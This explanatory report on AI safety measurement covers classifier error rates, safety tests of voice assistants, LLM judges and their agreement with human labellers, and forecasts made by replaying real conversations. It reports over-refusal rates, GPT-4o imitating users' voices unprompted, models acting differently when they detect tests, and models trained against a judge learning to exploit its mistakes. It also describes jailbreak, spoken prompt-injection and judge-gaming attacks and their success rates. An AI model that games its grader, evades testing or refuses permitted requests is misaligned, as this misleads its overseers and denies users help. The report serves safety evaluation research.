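Even with a constant error rate, a classifier is more likely to wrongly interrupt a longer conversation. If it wrongly stops 0.05% of harmless exchanges and its mistakes are independent, a user has about a 5% chance of at least one interruption in 100 harmless exchanges. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster by topic, with repeated interruptions in a conversation about pesticides and few or none in one about gardening.

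Anthropic's tests don't fully cover this problem. In the experiment where only 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, Cunningham and colleagues had cut the stored exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. Many everyday chats are shorter, but a user who attaches a book or a large program can easily exceed that limit.

The mixture of users also affects how often a classifier refuses. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the 2025 design and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic the rates were 0.073% and 0.038%.

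A new group of users could raise the false positive rate even if the probe doesn't change. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of legitimate security questions. If security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, the probe's overall false positive rate is about 0.8%. If the product becomes popular with security students and that share rises to 30%, the rate more than triples, to 2.5%.

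## Safety tests of voice assistants

Most safety tests use typed text. A voice assistant receives sound, often from a room with several people in it, and has about a second to start talking. It can therefore fail on a request that it would handle well if it were typed.

### The path of a spoken turn

On a smart speaker, a turn begins with a wake word. According to Amazon, its Echo speakers send no sound to the company's servers until they detect this word, usually "Alexa".

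In a chained design, one program turns the recording into text, a language model answers the text, and another program reads the answer aloud. The language model works as an ordinary text assistant, so engineers can check the transcript before the model answers and the answer before anyone hears it. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this design for products that need approvals or a lasting record. However, a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and age, and an error in it affects every later step. For example, if "sixteen tablets" is transcribed as "six tablets", the speaker may get an answer for the wrong dose.

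In a speech-to-speech design, a single model takes in and produces audio. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, works this way and responds in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The model has access to the tone of voice, but a text classifier needs a transcript from another program. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns that the transcript of the user's words may arrive after the model has started to reply. It also advises developers to treat the transcript as a rough guide, because the model may have interpreted the audio differently. As a result, a classifier could approve a different question from the one the model answers.

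OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide* describes built-in checks only for the output of live voice agents. Developers can check the input first by turning off automatic replies, but the user then has to wait for the check.

### What can be checked in a second

Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, said at an Amazon conference in 2025 that a spoken answer has to come within a second or two (automatically generated transcript in Kazuya, *Building and managing conversational AI at scale*). This limit leaves no time to check a long reply before the assistant starts speaking.

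OpenAI's software for live voice checks the transcript of the reply every 100 characters by default, and once more at the end. This often catches an unsafe reply before the user hears it, because the model produces text faster than the voice can read it.

Some assumed speeds show the limits of checking an answer while the assistant speaks it. People speak about 150 words a minute, or roughly 15 characters a second. Suppose the assistant speaks at that rate, the model writes five times as fast, and each check takes half a second. The first 100 characters are ready to check after 1.3 seconds, and the result arrives at 1.8 seconds, when the user has heard about 27 characters. The check can stop a dangerous instruction in the second sentence, but it comes too late for a long answer that opens with "Yes, that's quite safe". Checking all of a 100-word answer before speaking would delay the first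 word by more than eight seconds.

The time limit also rules out some of the better safety methods. Luu Tran, an engineer on Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on large language models, says in the same talk that models take far longer to write text than to read it. He advises against having a model write out its reasoning in a live product. Deliberative alignment and classifiers that reason about a written policy both depend on written-out reasoning.

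To save time, Alexa+ starts acting on a fast model's prediction of what the user wants while a slower, more accurate model processes the same request. If the two models' results differ, the software discards the fast model's prediction. Tran adds that this is acceptable only for actions that are harmless or easy to undo. That would allow switching on a light early, but not unlocking the front door.

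### Imitating the user's voice

Transcript checks can't detect problems with the assistant's voice. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI found rare cases of the model replying in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. A criminal could use the same ability to impersonate someone.

OpenAI made a few preset voices with actors and trained the model to use them. OpenAI also added a classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset as the audio streams, and ends the conversation if they differ. In internal tests, the classifier had a recall of 1.0, with a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

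The false positive rate can't be calculated from these figures alone, because precision also depends on the share of test conversations that contained a wrong voice. In English, the rate would be about 4% if half of them did and about 0.5% if a tenth did. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

Other restrictions on audio led to over-refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, and correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. But the final model still correctly handled only 83% of permitted requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that the model also declined to name the genre of a piece of music.

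### The same requests, typed and spoken

The easiest way to test a speech model is to convert an existing text test to audio with text-to-speech software. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, whose training on text had largely carried over to speech. The model avoided unsafe replies on 95% of the typed items and 93% of the spoken ones, and avoided over-refusal on 81% and 82%, respectively.

Newer models show much the same pattern for plainly harmful requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of speech models from several companies in English and Chinese. GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91% of such requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests when they were typed and 92.1% when they were spoken clearly. When attackers applied pressure over several turns, most models refused fewer than 15% of typed requests, while refusals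 of spoken requests fell less. The researchers suggest that the models tend to write long, detailed answers to typed attacks but give short refusals to spoken ones.

When asked to repeat or save a secret, such as an account number, Gemini-3-Pro leaked it in 23.9% of typed tests and 77.7% of tests in clear speech. Wang, Liu and colleagues present this as a general weakness of speech, but they found it only in Google's two models. All five open versions leaked slightly less in speech than in writing, and the researchers could not test GPT-4o-Audio with text.

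A smaller comparison in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found that neither speech nor text consistently led to more toxic replies. Phi4, a Microsoft model, gave somewhat more toxic replies to speech, and Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to text.

Many people mix languages when they speak, so *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested nine speech models on harmful requests that combined English with another language. The average refusal rate was 79.3%, down from 81.5% for requests in a single language, but the share of successful attacks barely changed, from 16.4% to 17.0%. Differences between models were much larger. Nearly 47% of single-language attacks on Voxtral succeeded, almost three times the average.

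### Risks that only the sound reveals

A text safety test read aloud by a machine covers only the risks that are already in the words. In the second half of *VoxSafeBench*, the words are harmless and the risk comes from the speaker or the room. For example, a child asks how to drill holes in a wall with a power drill. The correct response mentions that the speaker sounds like a child and suggests getting an adult.

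Every model received a general reminder that the voice and background might matter. As a control, the researchers gave text models the same words with the missing fact written out, such as "The speaker is a child", and reported the safest result from three models. The table gives the share of replies that acknowledged the risk and either added a warning or declined.

| What the recording reveals | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-4o-Audio | Text models given the fact in writing |
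|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 39.5% | 0% | 92.5% |
| The speaker is angry and asks about a dangerous tool | 16.3% | 0% | 88.8% |
| The speaker slurs their words | 76.1% | 2.7% | 100% |
| A child is in the background | 42.5% | 0% | 99.5% |

When the researchers asked directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, the leading models could usually tell. They had this information but did not use it, so better audio perception alone would not fix the problem.

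The scoring is strict, because a cautious reply that doesn't mention the child earns no credit. Kimi-Audio scored 0.3% on children's voices, although it directly answered only a third of those requests. Strict scoring doesn't explain GPT-4o-Audio's result, since that model answered all of them directly. A more serious objection is that a high-scoring assistant could wrongly refuse innocent users. For example, an assistant that refuses to help anyone with slurred speech start a car would also refuse a driver whose speech has been slurred since a stroke.

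Other people in the room create two further problems. When a user raised a sensitive subject within earshot of others, Gemini-3-Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases, and GPT-4o-Audio did so in 8.3%. The researchers also tested a spoken form of prompt injection, in which an unsafe instruction is hidden behind a harmless request. Depending on the model, 47% to 82% of the resulting unsafe replies were to instructions that the model handled safely when they were given alone.

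Background sound can also show that an alarming sentence is harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests for over-refusal by pairing harmful-sounding speech with sounds that give it an innocent context, such as those of an emergency response. A classifier given only the transcript would miss that context.

Most of these tests use synthetic speech. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests audio models as safety graders, notes that its synthetic dialogues lack much of the overlapping talk, background activity and variety of speakers found in real conversation. OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o less safe. When Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated four of their tests with human recordings, average scores changed by only about three percentage points.

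Their test is less informative about misheard words. Before testing, they discarded every synthetic clip in which a speech recognizer got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, but at most 5.3% for any variety of Chinese. The filter keeps recognition errors from distorting the results, but it also excludes some of the speech an assistant is most likely to misunderstand.

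### Shorter answers, less advice

All these studies test models rather than the finished products people use. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the voice and text interfaces of four assistants in July 2026. The researchers gave each the same story, in which a quarrel over perfume turns physical and the distressed speaker falls down the stairs and bumps their head. British medical guidance says that anyone with concerns after a head injury should get medical advice. The researchers collected 30 replies from each interface and checked whether each reply told the user to seek care.

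| Assistant | Advised care, text | Advised care, voice | Median words, text | Median words, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

Lee and colleagues argue that brevity cannot fully explain the drop, because GPT's spoken and written replies had similar median lengths. But the nine spoken GPT replies without the advice were much shorter, with a median of 26 words compared with 140 for the others. Length may therefore explain more of the drop than the researchers allow.

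The test also stops after one reply, and spoken conversation has shorter turns. GPT asked about the user's safety or injuries in 15 spoken replies but only 4 written ones, so it might have given some of the missing advice after the user answered. Grok's drop is too large to be chance, but the drops of five for Claude and Gemini are weaker evidence, and the study covers only one story.

The researchers also sent the story to models through the providers' developer interfaces rather than the consumer apps. None of the 120 replies included a question about whether the user was safe. Because the developer interfaces used different models from the apps, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the app. It does show that testing a developer version can be misleading about the consumer product.

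### Alexa and the penny challenge

Alexa gave dangerous advice years before it used a large language model to hold conversations. In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked an Echo speaker for a challenge. Alexa replied that it had found something on the web, named the website, and told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Doing so can cause electric shocks and fires (Tom's Guide, *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*). Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and shouted "No, Alexa, no!", according to Deseret News (2021). The girl said she was too smart to try it.

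The danger came from a web page that Alexa read aloud in response to an innocent request, and nobody had attacked the system. Unlike the drill question, the reply was also dangerous in writing, so a text classifier could have caught it before Alexa spoke. Mixmag's *Alexa told 10-year-old to put penny in a plug socket* reports that Livdahl posted the reply on Twitter and that Amazon told the BBC it had acted quickly to fix the error once it became aware of it. The quoted statement doesn't give the cause or the number of other people who heard the same answer.

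A voice assistant in the home can also act for the wrong person. Fortune (2017) reports that Echo speakers in viewers' homes started placing orders after a television presenter repeated a little girl's words about Alexa ordering her a dollhouse. Amazon lets owners require a spoken code for purchases, but Popular Science's *How to keep your kid from ordering four pounds of cookies* points out that a smart child could learn it. The problem remains with the newer Alexa+, which would read out orders and calendar entries to anyone who asked, according to a reviewer in Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday*.

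### What Amazon has published about Alexa+

Alexa+ can fail in many more ways than the original Alexa. Amazon's writers used to script Alexa's jokes and its answers to marriage proposals. In Association for Advancing Automation's *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, Alexa's head, Daniel Rausch, says that more than 70 models now support the assistant, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude, and that its answers vary. Engineers can only sample a language model's output before release, whereas they can read every line of a script.

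Tran's account of the 2025 rebuild of a system with 600 million devices shows how errors accumulate. To set a reminder, the model has to choose the right service, the right function within it, the details the function needs, and the value of each detail. If each choice is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, only about 92% of reminders are set correctly. The engineers added examples to the model's instructions to improve accuracy, but beyond a certain point more examples reduced it.

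Tran says that his team did not trust the models to behave safely. They instructed the models to do so and added separate checks on inputs and outputs. The Register's *How Amazon red-teamed Alexa+ to keep your kids from ordering 50 pizzas* (2025) gives examples of possible failures, including a teenager hijacking the assistant and an oven turning on and starting a fire. Testing for these requires a simulated or real home with several people in it, because the harm depends on who spoke and which appliance responded.

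Amazon has published more measurements for Nova Sonic, a speech-to-speech model that it sells to developers. These results do not necessarily apply to Alexa+, which combines many models.

| Subject | Public evidence from Amazon |
|---|---|
| Nova Sonic's recognition of regional accents and speech in noisy rooms | Word error rates, which Amazon measured itself |
| Reasoning, instruction following and tool use by its successor, Nova 2 Sonic | Benchmark results from AWS, Amazon's cloud business |
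| Red-teaming of the Nova models | A description from Amazon of automated, manual and outside testing |
| Content moderation in Nova Sonic | A mention in AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Sonic, a new speech-to-speech model* (2025), without figures |
| Safety checks in Alexa+ | Tran's description, without figures |

The word error rates are relevant to safety because a misheard request can lead to a wrong dose or order. But they weight all words equally, even though mishearing "sixteen" as "six" matters more than missing the word "please".

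There is much less public evidence on the safety of voice assistants than on that of text assistants. OpenAI has published ChatGPT's failure rates per 100,000 real turns in twenty categories, but no comparable figures appear to be public for Alexa+ or any other voice assistant. The closest comparison of finished products by voice and by text uses only one story, about a fall down the stairs.

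## Agreement studies: how well language models grade safety

A few researchers can read 240 replies about a fall down the stairs, but not every reply to hundreds of thousands of automated attacks, or enough live traffic to find a failure that occurs five times in 100,000 turns. Language models acting as judges do most of the grading at that scale. OpenAI's failure rates for ChatGPT, the comparison of refusals with safe completions, and many of the attack success rates above depend on these judges' verdicts, so the judges' errors carry over into the results.

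### How engineers build a judge

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a carefully written prompt that includes the grading criteria. For the ibuprofen question, one criterion might be that a reply fails if it tells the maximum dose to someone who has just written about wanting to die. The engineers add the whole conversation to the prompt and ask the judge to explain how the criteria apply before giving a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", or a score from 1 to 5.

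Engineers also need human labels to check the judge's verdicts against. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of replies with these labels a golden set. Ideally, it contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, written by several models. In practice, harmful replies are hard to find, and nobody knows which ones they are until people have labelled them. Engineers who adjust the judge until it matches the labels need a second labelled set for the final check, because the judge may fit the first set too closely.

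### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of replies that the judge and the human labellers label the same way. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 replies, the judge and the labellers each label five as harmful, but not the same five.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| People: harmless | 5 | 990 | 995 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

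The judge agreed with people on 99% of the replies, although it missed every harmful reply and flagged only harmless ones. A program that never flagged anything would agree on 99.5%. Because the judge flagged as many replies as people did, anyone who saw only the failure rate would think it had graded perfectly.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

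Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people flagged replies at their observed rates but independently of each other. In the example, *p*ₑ is 0.005 × 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.995, or 0.99005, and kappa is −0.005. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this judge is useless for finding the replies that people would flag.

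Kappa can also be low for a good judge when nearly all the items have the same label. The invented detector from the first section, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, has a kappa of 0.95 on a test set in which half the messages are harmful. On its billion live messages, of which 10 in 100,000 are harmful, its kappa is 0.16. *MME-Safety* (2026), a test of models that read both images and text, reports a real case. GPT-4o's labels for the replies had an average kappa of 0.79 with those of human annotators, but only 0.63 on whether a reply was relevant. Raw agreement on relevance was high, but kappa was lower because nearly every reply was relevant.

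Collot and colleagues, at Meta, therefore recommend recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of harmless items that a judge correctly passes (one minus the false positive rate). Neither measure depends on how common failures are. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 replies broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 other replies, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B was more accurate overall (90% versus 85%), but a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 92%.

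They prefer judge A because it has the higher Youden's *J*, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. If two assistants' true failure rates differ by 10 percentage points, their measured rates will differ by *J* × 10 points, which is 6.1 points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B.

This rule works less well for rare failures, because *J* doesn't account for the random variation that false alarms add. If only one reply in 1,000 were a failure, judge A would flag 14.6% of all replies and judge B 7.6%, nearly all of them by mistake. Detecting the same difference between two assistants would then take about 12% fewer replies with judge B than with judge A, despite judge B's lower *J*.

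### Judges compared with people

HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two public attack tests from 2024, gave researchers shared judges. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that HarmBench's judge is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, which its makers trained for the task and first checked on 600 human-labelled samples. StrongREJECT's judge scores each reply between 0 and 1 instead of giving a yes or no.

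Judges like these agreed well with people in their developers' own tests, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results on replies to attacks. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and compared the verdicts of four judges, including HarmBench's, with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, where random guessing would score 50%.

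That result applies only to replies that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged, because people labelled no others. This excluded most plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to grade. Still, the flagged replies are the ones that an attack success rate counts. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, which would give the judge a precision of 22%. But the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped, so the precision is uncertain.

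False alarms distort results most when an attack gets many tries. A Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as a success if the judge flags any of the replies. If all 10,000 replies were harmless and the judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 at random, the attack would still almost certainly count as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the weakest afterwards. Taking a vote among several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

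Judges do better on ordinary conversations, though the evidence has its own problems. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations that users of Replika, a companion app, had posted on Reddit. The models sorted the conversations into eight kinds of harm and a category for no harm. Accuracy ranged from 26% for a small Llama model to about 85% for GPT-4o. Most models had trouble recognising manipulation and flagged too many harmless conversations.

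However, one person labelled the data, and their first labels had a kappa of only 0.59 with the models' combined vote. The annotator then revised the labels while able to see the models' predictions. The final accuracy figures therefore partly measure how closely the models match labels that their own predictions influenced.

*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 replies from a test covering South Asian languages. The average kappa was 0.64, and it rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. The paper suggests that many of the disagreements were borderline cases, but the small rise is weak evidence for this.

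### Style, length and wording

A judge should give the same verdict on a dangerous instruction whether it appears in a list or a story. Eiras and colleagues tested this by having another language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies in three styles. A person who labelled the rewritten replies agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of them. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge missed.

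| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Of the 50 harmful replies, HarmBench's judge missed 12 more when they were written as stories than in the original style, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. WildGuard missed five more. Llama Guard did not miss more of the harmful replies as stories, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. An assistant that often answers in stories could look safer than a rival under HarmBench's judge without being safer.

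Length can have a similar effect. HarmBench's judge missed 24% of the harmful replies after the researchers added a long harmless passage to each, and as many as 94% when they made the passage much longer. Real replies can also contain one dangerous sentence among pages of good advice.

Even changes that carry no information affect some verdicts. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 grading tasks covering safety, toxicity, political replies and the detection of AI-written text. They repeated the same question, added a random string of characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average, these changes altered between 2% and 9% of a model's verdicts.

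### Grading a related model

Developers often grade their assistants with their own models, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-5 Thinking to label replies by GPT-5.4. The grading model might favour replies that resemble its own, or miss mistakes that it would also make. But a related model may also score higher because its replies are better, so testing for favouritism requires human labels or known answers for each assistant's replies.

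Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, made this kind of comparison with exam questions instead of safety cases. Two judges, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, graded answers by Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, Gemma 4 had a *J* of only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3, its predecessor, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's. Mistral Large, which comes from another company, showed much the same pattern, with 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, so Gemma 3's biology answers seem to have been hard for any judge to grade, rather than just for a related one. One related pair can't rule out favouritism elsewhere, but the results show that a judge's accuracy on one assistant may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

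### Verdicts under pressure

*Jagged Judges* also tested whether the judges would change their verdicts by challenging each one. The four scripted challenges included mild doubt and an invented claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. On average, the first challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When another language model argued against the verdict for ten turns and adapted its case to the judge's answers, between 62% and 91% of verdicts changed, depending on the task.

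Claude Opus 4.6 had the most consistent verdicts when the question was repeated or the prompt changed slightly, with only 2% changing. Under sustained pressure, 44% of its verdicts changed, a weakness that repeating the question does not reveal.

Where the correct label was known, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, compared with 70% under the adaptive arguments. Part of this is expected by chance. If a judge starts out right on 60% of the items and changes verdicts at random, 60% of the changes will be for the worse, so the scripted results do not show that pressure is more likely to change correct verdicts than incorrect ones.

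The researchers deliberately chose difficult items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, although the adaptive arguments still changed 70%. Most judges also grade a reply once and never receive an objection, so the results matter most for a product that lets users, or AI agents acting for them, appeal a moderation decision.

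Verdicts were most likely to change when the nine models had disagreed at the start. Engineers can therefore send such items to human reviewers first, whichever judge they use, but a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

### When people disagree

All these studies treat human labels as the truth, but people also disagree with each other about safety. To measure how much, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters were spread across genders, age groups and ethnic groups. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them counted as an unsafe rating. After removing 19 careless raters, the researchers had 104 ratings for every conversation, compared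 with the usual three to five.

Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Safety experts had also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" where the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened.

Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with each other. Latino raters agreed most on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance, but the average share choosing the most popular answer was highest among White raters.

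Some of the disagreement came from misread instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled each rater's choices and found that some had judged the entire conversation when the task was to judge only the last reply. Some also considered it harmful for the chatbot to ask a follow-up question, especially on a controversial subject. Better instructions could fix the misreading, but the objection to follow-up questions may be a sincere opinion.

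A small panel hides such differences. Suppose 40% of the population would call a certain reply unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 35% of the time, so the label depends on which raters are chosen. A judge that disagrees with that label hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The right standard for a judge therefore depends on the purpose of the measurement. If the aim is to count violations of the provider's content policy, the best standard is the labels of several people who know the policy well and have worked independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. If the aim is to find out which replies users consider harmful, the judge should predict the spread of users' opinions rather than one answer, and experts are the wrong standard, given the 34% figure. In both cases, the judge's agreement with people needs to be compared with people's agreement with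 each other on the same replies, because even specialists differ, including clinicians who grade replies about mental health.

### Correcting the count

Once engineers have chosen a standard and measured the judge's recall and specificity against it, they can correct its count. The judge flags real failures that it catches and harmless replies that it gets wrong, so

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

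Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, where recall is usually called sensitivity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the sample of replies and the human labels.

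Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of replies as unsafe and has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99.7%. The true rate of unsafe replies is (0.005 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.997 − 1), or 0.002 / 0.897, which is about 0.22%. More than half of the flags are false alarms. The result is very sensitive to specificity, and would fall to zero if specificity were 99.5%.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
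| 99.9% | 0.44% |
| 99.7% | 0.22% |
| 99.5% | 0% |
| 99.4% | −0.11%, which is impossible |

Recall affects the estimate far less. If it were 70% instead of 90%, with specificity still at 99.7%, the estimate would rise from 0.22% to 0.29%. When failures are rare, engineers therefore have to know specificity very precisely, including for forecasts that use a judge to grade replayed conversations.

Measuring a judge's specificity precisely takes many labels. If people label 1,000 harmless replies and the judge wrongly flags three, the best estimate of specificity is 99.7%, but anything from about 99.1% to 99.9% is plausible. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.5%. Estimating specificity to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 11,500 harmless replies. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labelling work according to which error adds more uncertainty. In this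 example, their variance formula implies labelling about 80 harmless replies for each harmful one, whereas a balanced golden set has equal numbers of each.

Checking the flagged replies takes much less work. If people review 400 of them and find 160 real failures, 60% of the flags are false alarms. False alarms then make up 0.3% of all replies, which gives a specificity of 99.7%, give or take about 0.02 percentage points. If recall is 90%, the true failure rate is between about 0.20% and 0.25%. Recall is harder to measure, because this judge misses about one failure in every 4,500 replies, and someone would have to read thousands of unflagged replies to find a few.

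#### Reusing error rates for a new model

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new assistant would save work. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new assistant fails more or less often, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler shows that the correction can fail when those rates change. On the biology questions, reusing the old rates made the better model appear worse, and the confidence interval did not reveal the problem.

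A much smaller change can mislead engineers about a rare failure. Suppose an old assistant and a new one both fail 0.22% of the time, but the new one's style lowers the judge's specificity from 99.7% to 99.6%. The judge flags 0.6% of the new assistant's replies, and correcting for the judge's old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 0.33%. The new assistant appears to fail 50% more often than the old one, although only the rate of false alarms has changed.

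Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each assistant before comparing them. He also tested PPI++, a method that starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample of the assistant's own replies and uses the judge to refine it. In his simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable when the judge was weak, but it needs new human labels for every assistant.

### Using a judge as a training reward

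When developers use a judge only to measure safety, its mistakes distort the reported rate. If they use its grades as a training reward, the assistant can also learn to exploit those mistakes, just as it can exploit a reward model's.

The correction formula can then fail without any visible sign. Suppose training removes every harmful reply that the judge in the worked example would catch and leaves the 10% that it misses. The true failure rate falls from 0.22% to 0.022%, and the judge's recall falls from 90% to zero because it misses every harmful reply that remains. The judge still flags 0.3% of replies, all of them harmless, and the formula estimates a failure rate of zero.

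*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides some indirect evidence from attacks. GCG searches for text that makes a model comply with a forbidden request, and a variant also uses a judge's score to guide the search. The researchers measured how often JailJudge, one of their four judges, scored a harmful reply above a harmless one. On Llama 3.1's replies, it did so 64% of the time for ordinary GCG but only 48% for the variant, slightly worse than guessing. Human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed. But the judges' scores did not rise consistently either, and the search altered prompts instead of training an assistant, so the experiment does not show how fast a model in training would learn a judge's mistakes.

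Engineers who use a judge as a reward therefore need a different judge to measure the result, and new human labels on replies the assistant wrote after training. They need the labels because the second judge may pass the same harmful replies as the first.

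## Replaying past conversations to forecast failures

Even a perfect judge can grade only the replies it receives. Most tests before release use prompts that somebody wrote or selected because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so the results reveal little about ordinary use. For example, a team looking for dangerous advice is unlikely to ask an arithmetic question and check whether the assistant pretended to search the web for the answer. Models can also detect many tests, and may behave differently when they do.

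OpenAI's deployment simulation, announced in June 2026, addresses both problems by using real conversations. It gives an unreleased model the openings of past chats to forecast how often that model will fail. Williams and colleagues, whose study also supplied the ChatGPT failure rates in the first section, compared such forecasts with what happened after release.

### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

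1. Software draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a set-up that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
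4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and measure how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the same judge grades a sample of its real conversations. The researchers check whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast was.

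Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 the ibuprofen question after three messages about a headache. GPT-5.4 receives those three messages, GPT-5.2's replies to them, and the ibuprofen question, then writes its own answer.

The formula for prevalence shows what this achieves. If *f* is again the probability of failure on a type of input, then

forecast = sum over types of (share of the old model's traffic × *f* in the replay)

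real rate = sum over types of (share of the new model's traffic × *f* in live use)

A replay uses the mix of conversations that users had instead of one chosen by a tester, so its failure rate can serve as the forecast without conversion. The forecast can still be wrong if people use the new model differently, or if the model behaves differently in the replay than in the live product.

A replay also only approximates live use because the new model writes just one reply. Suppose the woman who has not slept for four days has been talking to a cautious old model. The new model continues a conversation that has gone well so far, but in live use it might have encouraged her beliefs from the first message. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

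Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half of all failures both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

### Forecasts and results

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the twenty failure categories, eleven cover disallowed content and nine cover misbehaviour such as inventing tool results.

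The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

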